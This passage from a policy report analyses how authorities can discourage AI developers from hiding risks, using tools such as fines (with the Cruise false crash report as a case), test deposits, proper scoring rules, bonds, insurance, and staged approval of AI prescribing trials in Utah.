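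Personal liability is attractive for AI because a manager cannot escape it by letting the company go bankrupt. It also gives the nominated person a good reason to refuse to sign a risk estimate until the missing tests are done. But staff who fear prison may write less down, or describe everything so cautiously that the authority learns nothing from the estimate. There is not yet enough experience to tell which effect is stronger. The offences did not take effect when the Act became law in May 2024, and there appear to be no reports of prosecutions under them.

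### What Cruise paid

The best-documented American case of false safety reports about an autonomous system involves Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mainly by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over without detecting that she was underneath, dragging her more than 20 feet.

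According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees described the crash to regulators in a video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of it, but technical problems kept the relevant part from playing. That afternoon the company filed a written report that also left out the dragging. It supplied the full video the same day but did not correct its written account, even in a further report ten days after the crash. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, discovered the omission by watching the video it had requested.

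| Recipient | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | $1,500,000 | Incomplete crash reports |
| Federal government (criminal fine) | $500,000 | A false record meant to influence an investigation |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information for 15 days, at $7,500 a day |
| Injured pedestrian | $8,000,000 | Settlement |

Cruise's three penalties came to about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of its settlement with the pedestrian, as reported in SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024). The $112,500 fine from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) was the maximum for the 15 days at issue, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000, and the commission issued a ruling asking it to explain why that amount was reasonable.

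Fines of this size would not deter a developer from making a false statement to win a valuable award. If the statement raised the developer's chance of a $100 million approval by ten percentage points, it would be worth $10 million. That is nearly five times what Cruise paid in penalties, so the developer would profit even if it were certain to face the same penalties.

Losing permission to operate was much more serious for Cruise. After California's motor vehicle department withdrew its licence to run driverless cars, the company stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled all 950 of its cars, Newsday reports. Regulators said the cars were a danger to the public, so the withdrawal was not simply a punishment for the reports, but it shows that an authority's strongest threat may be its power over the licence.

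Cruise made its false reports after it had permission to operate, and they described a crash that regulators already knew about. The regulator could check the reports against video of the crash. If a developer leaves a bad test out of a pre-award estimate, the authority has no similar record to check the estimate against unless it has made the developer keep its test logs.

### Tests that unsafe applicants cannot profit from

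Instead of punishing a developer that submits an unsafe system, an authority can make applying unprofitable in the first place. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, studied a regulator that approves a product if it passes a statistical test. Suppose an unsafe product has a probability *a* of passing by luck, approval is worth *R*, and the test costs the applicant *C*. An applicant that knows its product is unsafe will stay away if

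*aR* ≤ *C*.

The regulator should therefore set *a* no higher than the cost of the test divided by the value of approval. For an average late-stage drug trial, Tetenov puts this at around 15%, which is looser than the 5% researchers usually use.

The cost of a trial may not deter companies with ineffective products if approval is profitable enough. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, consider a drug trial that costs $10 million and leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company gains $40 million on average, so it applies. If there are 20 times as many ineffective drugs as effective ones, and 80% of effective drugs pass, then 56% of approved drugs will be ineffective.

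Bates and colleagues also looked at simplified versions of American drug approval, assuming that trials cost $50 million. If approval were worth $10 billion, a company testing a placebo would lose $44 million on average under a rule requiring two successful trials. If one success in two trials were enough, it would gain $444 million on average. They note that this second rule is more lenient than the regulator's usual practice, although the regulator has approved a drug on such evidence.

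Frontier AI offers large profits, and testing it has so far been cheap. If a release is worth $10 billion and the required tests cost $5 million, the tests must wrongly approve no more than one unsafe model in 2,000 to keep developers from expecting a profit by submitting one. No existing set of capability evaluations is likely to be that reliable.

The authority can make up the difference with a deposit, which the developer gets back if its model passes and loses if it fails. An unsafe applicant then expects to gain *aR* − *C* − (1 − *a*)*D*, where *D* is the deposit. To deter it, the authority needs

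*D* ≥ (*aR* − *C*) / (1 − *a*).

With *a* at 5%, the deposit on a $10 billion release must be about $521 million.

| Value of the release | Deposit if 5% of unsafe models pass | Deposit if 1% pass |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | None | None |
| $1 billion | $47 million | $5 million |
| $10 billion | $521 million | $96 million |
| $100 billion | $5.3 billion | $1.0 billion |

A deposit deters unsafe applicants at less cost to honest developers than a fee that everyone pays. To keep out the same applicants, a fee on the $10 billion release would have to be $495 million, while a developer with a safe model that passes 80% of the time would lose $104 million of its deposit on average. A better test would reduce this loss, so developers as a group would have some reason to help the authority improve its tests.

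The deposit has to be larger than the minimum if it is also meant to make developers investigate. Bates and colleagues assume that an applicant already knows how good its product is. Suppose instead that the developer thinks its model has a one in five chance of being unsafe. With a deposit of $521 million, applying with an unsafe model breaks even on average, so the developer would pay nothing to find out in advance whether the model is safe. If the deposit were $1 billion larger, applying with an unsafe model would lose $950 million on average. A private check that revealed the truth would then be worth a fifth of that, $190 million, because the developer could avoid the loss by not applying if the model turned out to be unsafe.

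The authority also needs to know how much approval is worth to the company. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), which studies how a regulator should set its threshold for such applicants, assumes that the regulator knows the applicant's revenue and costs. If the authority values a release at $10 billion and sets the deposit at $521 million, but the release is really worth $20 billion, the deposit would deter nobody. It should be about $1.05 billion. If the deposit is too high, a cautious company with a safe model may decide not to risk half a billion dollars on a test that it could fail by bad luck. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) observes that a test's error rate depends on companies' attitudes to risk, because these affect who applies.

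Deposits also work badly if developers can train their models on the authority's test questions. If this raised an unsafe model's chance of passing from 5% to 50%, the deposit would have to be almost the full $10 billion that the release is worth. A deposit therefore works well only if the authority keeps the test questions secret until the developer has applied.

### Paying for accurate probabilities

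A developer that has to submit a probability could receive or owe money depending on how accurate it was. A *proper scoring rule* is a formula for doing this in which an honest probability gives the best result on average. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the quadratic version in 1950 to judge weather forecasts. If a developer reports a probability *q*, it pays the stake multiplied by (1 − *q*)² if the harm happens, and by *q*² if it does not. When the true probability is *p*, its average payment per dollar of stake is

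*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*².

This is smallest when *q* equals *p*. A report that is too low or too high adds (*p* − *q*)² to the average payment.

The logarithmic rule punishes false confidence more heavily. The developer pays the stake multiplied by −ln *q* if the harm happens, and by −ln(1 − *q*) if it does not. The table shows both rules with a stake of $100 million and a true risk of 1%.

| Rule and report | Payment if the harm happens | Payment if it does not | Average payment |
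|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, honest report of 1% | $98.0 million | $10,000 | $990,000 |
| Quadratic, false report of 0.1% | $99.8 million | $100 | $998,100 |
| Logarithmic, honest report of 1% | $461 million | $1.0 million | $5.6 million |
| Logarithmic, false report of 0.1% | $691 million | $100,000 | $7.0 million |

Understating the risk tenfold costs the developer about $8,100 on average under the quadratic rule and $1.4 million under the logarithmic one. The quadratic rule hardly distinguishes between small probabilities, so it is a poor choice for rare harms. The logarithmic rule distinguishes between them much better, but its payments have no upper limit. A developer that reported a probability of one in a million would owe almost $1.4 billion if the harm happened, which many companies could not pay.

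Neither rule will make a developer report honestly if a false report wins the award. Suppose a developer believes the risk is 1% but can secure an approval worth $100 million by reporting 0.1%. The stake would have to be about $7 billion under the logarithmic rule, and more than $1 trillion under the quadratic one, to cancel that gain. Scoring rules therefore work best for people whose income does not depend on the answer, such as outside experts and auditors, and for forecasts that do not affect the award.

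They also work for common failures, because small payments accumulate. In the earlier tender, the winner claimed that its system would miss one emergency message in 3,800, but the true rate was one in 1,000. Suppose the contract applies the logarithmic rule to each of 50,000 emergency messages a year, with a stake of $10,000 per message. The false claim would cost the supplier about $300,000 a year on average. The buyer could add a fixed fee to cover an honest supplier's average payment without changing the incentive.

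A scoring rule gives a developer no reason to avoid bad news. If a study shows that the risk is higher than expected, the developer can report the higher figure and pay less on average. But if the same figure also decides whether the developer gets a licence, reporting a higher one could lose it the licence. The authority could instead base the award on test results and score separate forecasts, such as how many serious faults users will report in the first six months. Someone other than the developer must then count the faults.

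### Liability, bonds and insurance

Courts can make a developer pay for harm without setting a charge in advance. Polinsky and Shavell found that, under strict liability, a firm gains nothing by hiding a risk. Extra damages for companies that knew of a danger would weaken this result, because a developer could reduce the damages it might owe by not looking for dangers. Courts that add such damages should also impose them on developers that skipped an obvious test.

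Bankruptcy limits how much a developer can pay after the harm. Suppose the developer in the worked example owns nothing except the $100 million it earns from the release. It can then pay only $100 million of a $140 million charge. This makes the weak test worth $79 million on average, still more than the $75 million from the full investigation. Raising the charge to $1 billion would change nothing, because the developer has no more money to lose.

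A *bond* solves this by collecting the money first. The developer places $140 million with an independent body before release and gets it back after, say, three years without serious harm. The return of the bond depends on what happens in use, whereas the return of the deposit described earlier depends on a test. If tying up the money costs the developer 5% a year after interest, the bond costs $21 million, about a fifth of what the release earns. A large company could easily afford this, but a small one might need a bank or insurer to guarantee the payment, and the guarantor would want to see the risk estimate first.

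Compulsory insurance could give insurers a reason to check developers' risk estimates. A model that has passed only the weak test causes $111 million of harm on average, so an insurer that had to cover all of it would have to charge more than the release is worth. After a full investigation, the expected loss is zero, and the insurer would charge little more than its expenses. The developer would therefore have to investigate fully to make a profit.

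Insurance encourages developers to investigate risk well only if the insurer can tell a good investigation from a bad one. If it charges every developer the same moderate premium, a developer gains nothing from a better test and will choose the weaker one. Insurers would need test logs and people who understand them, and most have no long record of AI accidents to use in calculating premiums.

AI is also hard to insure for two reasons. One fault in a widely used model can harm thousands of customers on the same day, so an insurer cannot rely on premiums from unaffected customers to cover the claims of a few. And the worst harms exceed what any insurer could pay. If a policy covers $1 billion and a model could do $100 billion of damage, the insurer has no financial reason to study losses above $1 billion, and the developer has one only to the extent that its own assets are still at risk.

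American nuclear law makes reactor operators buy private insurance and share the cost of a large accident at any plant, up to a limit. A similar shared fund for frontier developers would give them a reason to watch one another's safety work and to pay for studies that help them all. It would also weaken each developer's own incentive to avoid mistakes, because the others would pay most of the cost. The authority has to rely on refusing the award to guard against harm above the fund's limit.

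### Permission in stages

An authority can also give a developer a small award first and enlarge it as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions. The system may choose only from a short list of treatments for the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026).

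Utah had used stages before. In January 2026, its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy let the company Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions for chronic conditions under an agreement limited to 12 months (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician had to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which about 10% would be checked at random. Utah says that such an agreement is not an approval of the technology and that the trial period is for gathering evidence.

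Early supervision produces real data at little risk to patients, but it mainly detects common errors. If physicians found no serious error in the first 100 acne prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 250 prescriptions without a serious error it could be as high as 1.2%, and after 500 it could be 0.6%. If ten of 10,000 renewals are dangerously wrong, a 10% sample has a 35% chance of missing all ten.

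The stages, as reported, depend on the number of patients. An authority would give the developer a better incentive by making each stage depend on the error rate as well, because the developer could then reach a larger market sooner by finding and fixing faults before the trial starts. But the developer would also have a reason to hide errors during the trial, so it should not choose or reward the physicians who look for them.

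Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend the work of Bates and colleagues to rewards that arrive in stages. They use a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and rises with good results. For a system that does not meet the standard, the chance that the measure ever reaches a level *a* is at most 1/*a*. If the developer receives a reward *r*₁ when the evidence first reaches *a*₁, a further *r*₂ at *a*₂, and so on, a bad applicant cannot expect to profit as long as

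*r*₁/*a*₁ + *r*₂/*a*₂ + ... ≤ *C*.

If a trial of the system that passes on urgent patient messages costs the supplier $1 million, the authority could grant a limited licence worth $10 million when the evidence reaches 20, and a full licence worth another $500 million when it reaches 1,000. Each licence's value divided by its evidence threshold is $500,000, so each stage uses half of the permitted $1 million.

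One way to measure the evidence is to compare an unacceptable miss rate of one emergency in 1,000 with a rate of one in 5,000. Each emergency the system catches multiplies the evidence for the lower rate by about 1.0008. Each miss divides it by five, which undoes the evidence from about 2,000 catches. The system would earn its limited licence after about 3,700 emergencies without a miss and its full licence after about 8,600. During the early stages, a nurse could also read every message.

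The supplier gains no advantage by choosing when to stop. In an ordinary test, a supplier can keep testing and stop when a lucky run of results makes its system look good, but the limit of 1/*a* already accounts for this. However, the scheme assumes that the system stays the same and cannot take back a reward the supplier has already earned, so the authority would need a separate power to withdraw the licence.

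Economists disagree more about who should control testing than about whether to test in stages. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites several models in which a company tests more because the regulator demands more evidence than the company needs to convince itself. In the model in *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019), a company pays for research step by step until it convinces an evaluator or gives up. The paper finds that giving the company more control can be best for society when research is expensive, because a very demanding evaluator may make the company give up too soon.

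McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, studied a regulator whose applicant can stop experimenting at any time. The best rule in that model depends on the whole history of results, and the standard for approval falls over time, which keeps the applicant testing. This might be sensible for a useful medical system with moderate risks. Promising a falling standard would be dangerous for a model that might help people make biological weapons, because a developer with bad results could expect approval to become easier.

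Staged permission is least useful when the first failure could be a disaster. A few hundred supervised acne prescriptions can reveal a faulty system before it hurts many people. A limited release of a frontier model can show how customers use it and how often its filters fail, but a month without a catastrophe provides almost no evidence about a risk of 1 in 2,000 a year. If the developer lets people download the model, the authority cannot return to an earlier stage.

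### Whether the authority would enforce the penalty

All these payments and refusals become less effective if the developer expects the authority to relent. If the developer thinks the authority will collect the $140 million charge only one time in five, the charge would have to be $700 million to have the same effect. But a larger charge may make the authority less willing to collect, especially if its own services run on the developer's model and the developer says it could not survive the payment.

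American regulators could take Cruise's cars off the road because San Francisco could manage without them. If a health service has replaced the nurses who read patients' messages with an AI system, and the system proves unsafe, it faces a much harder choice between keeping the system running and leaving the messages unread. Keeping some of those nurses, or a second supplier, costs money every year, but it makes the threat to withdraw a licence believable.

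Governments sometimes punish suppliers they need. In October 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice announced that the weapons maker Raytheon had agreed to pay $428 million to settle civil claims, including claims that it had certified untruthful cost data, and $147 million to resolve criminal charges. The department deferred the prosecution for three years, so Raytheon could avoid a conviction by keeping to the agreement. In a later case, Raytheon and a company that had bought one of its businesses agreed to pay $8.4 million over allegations that Raytheon had not met cybersecurity requirements in defence contracts (U.S. Department of Justice's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*). Financial penalties seem realistic for an important supplier, but exclusion seems much less so. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk is an exception, but that dispute was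 over control of the model.

The Raytheon settlement over prices began with a whistleblower's lawsuit, according to the National Law Review. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers, so the buyer does not have to notice the fraud or start the case. An AI developer's engineers are more likely than any official to know that it left five bad test results out of its file, and a reward could persuade one of them to report it. This would protect against false statements, but a whistleblower cannot report the results of tests the company never ran.

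An authority may also hesitate because it wants the technology to succeed. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that on 20 April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board urged the state in a letter to suspend the Doctronic trial. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's reply the next day, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In October, Utah approved the acne trial. The state may have had good answers to the board, but the office that runs these trials exists partly to help companies try out AI, so it is not the ideal body to decide when to stop one.

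An authority can also threaten to delay a developer's future approvals, which is a milder threat that it could realistically carry out. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies behave well toward their regulator because much of their profit depends on products it has yet to approve. A frontier developer also expects to release new models regularly. If each month of delay costs the developer $10 million, adding two months to the review of each of its next three models would cost it $60 million without switching off anything that customers already use. This is less than half of the $140 million charge, so the authority would have to combine the delays with a payment.

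Bonds and deposits are the easiest penalties to enforce, because the developer has already handed over the money. The licence can specify when the developer loses it, such as after more than 25 missed emergencies in the first 50,000. A system that misses one in 1,000 would almost certainly exceed that number, while one that misses one in 4,000 almost never would. An independent body should hold the money and count the failures, so that the health service does not have to choose between collecting the penalty and keeping its supplier happy.
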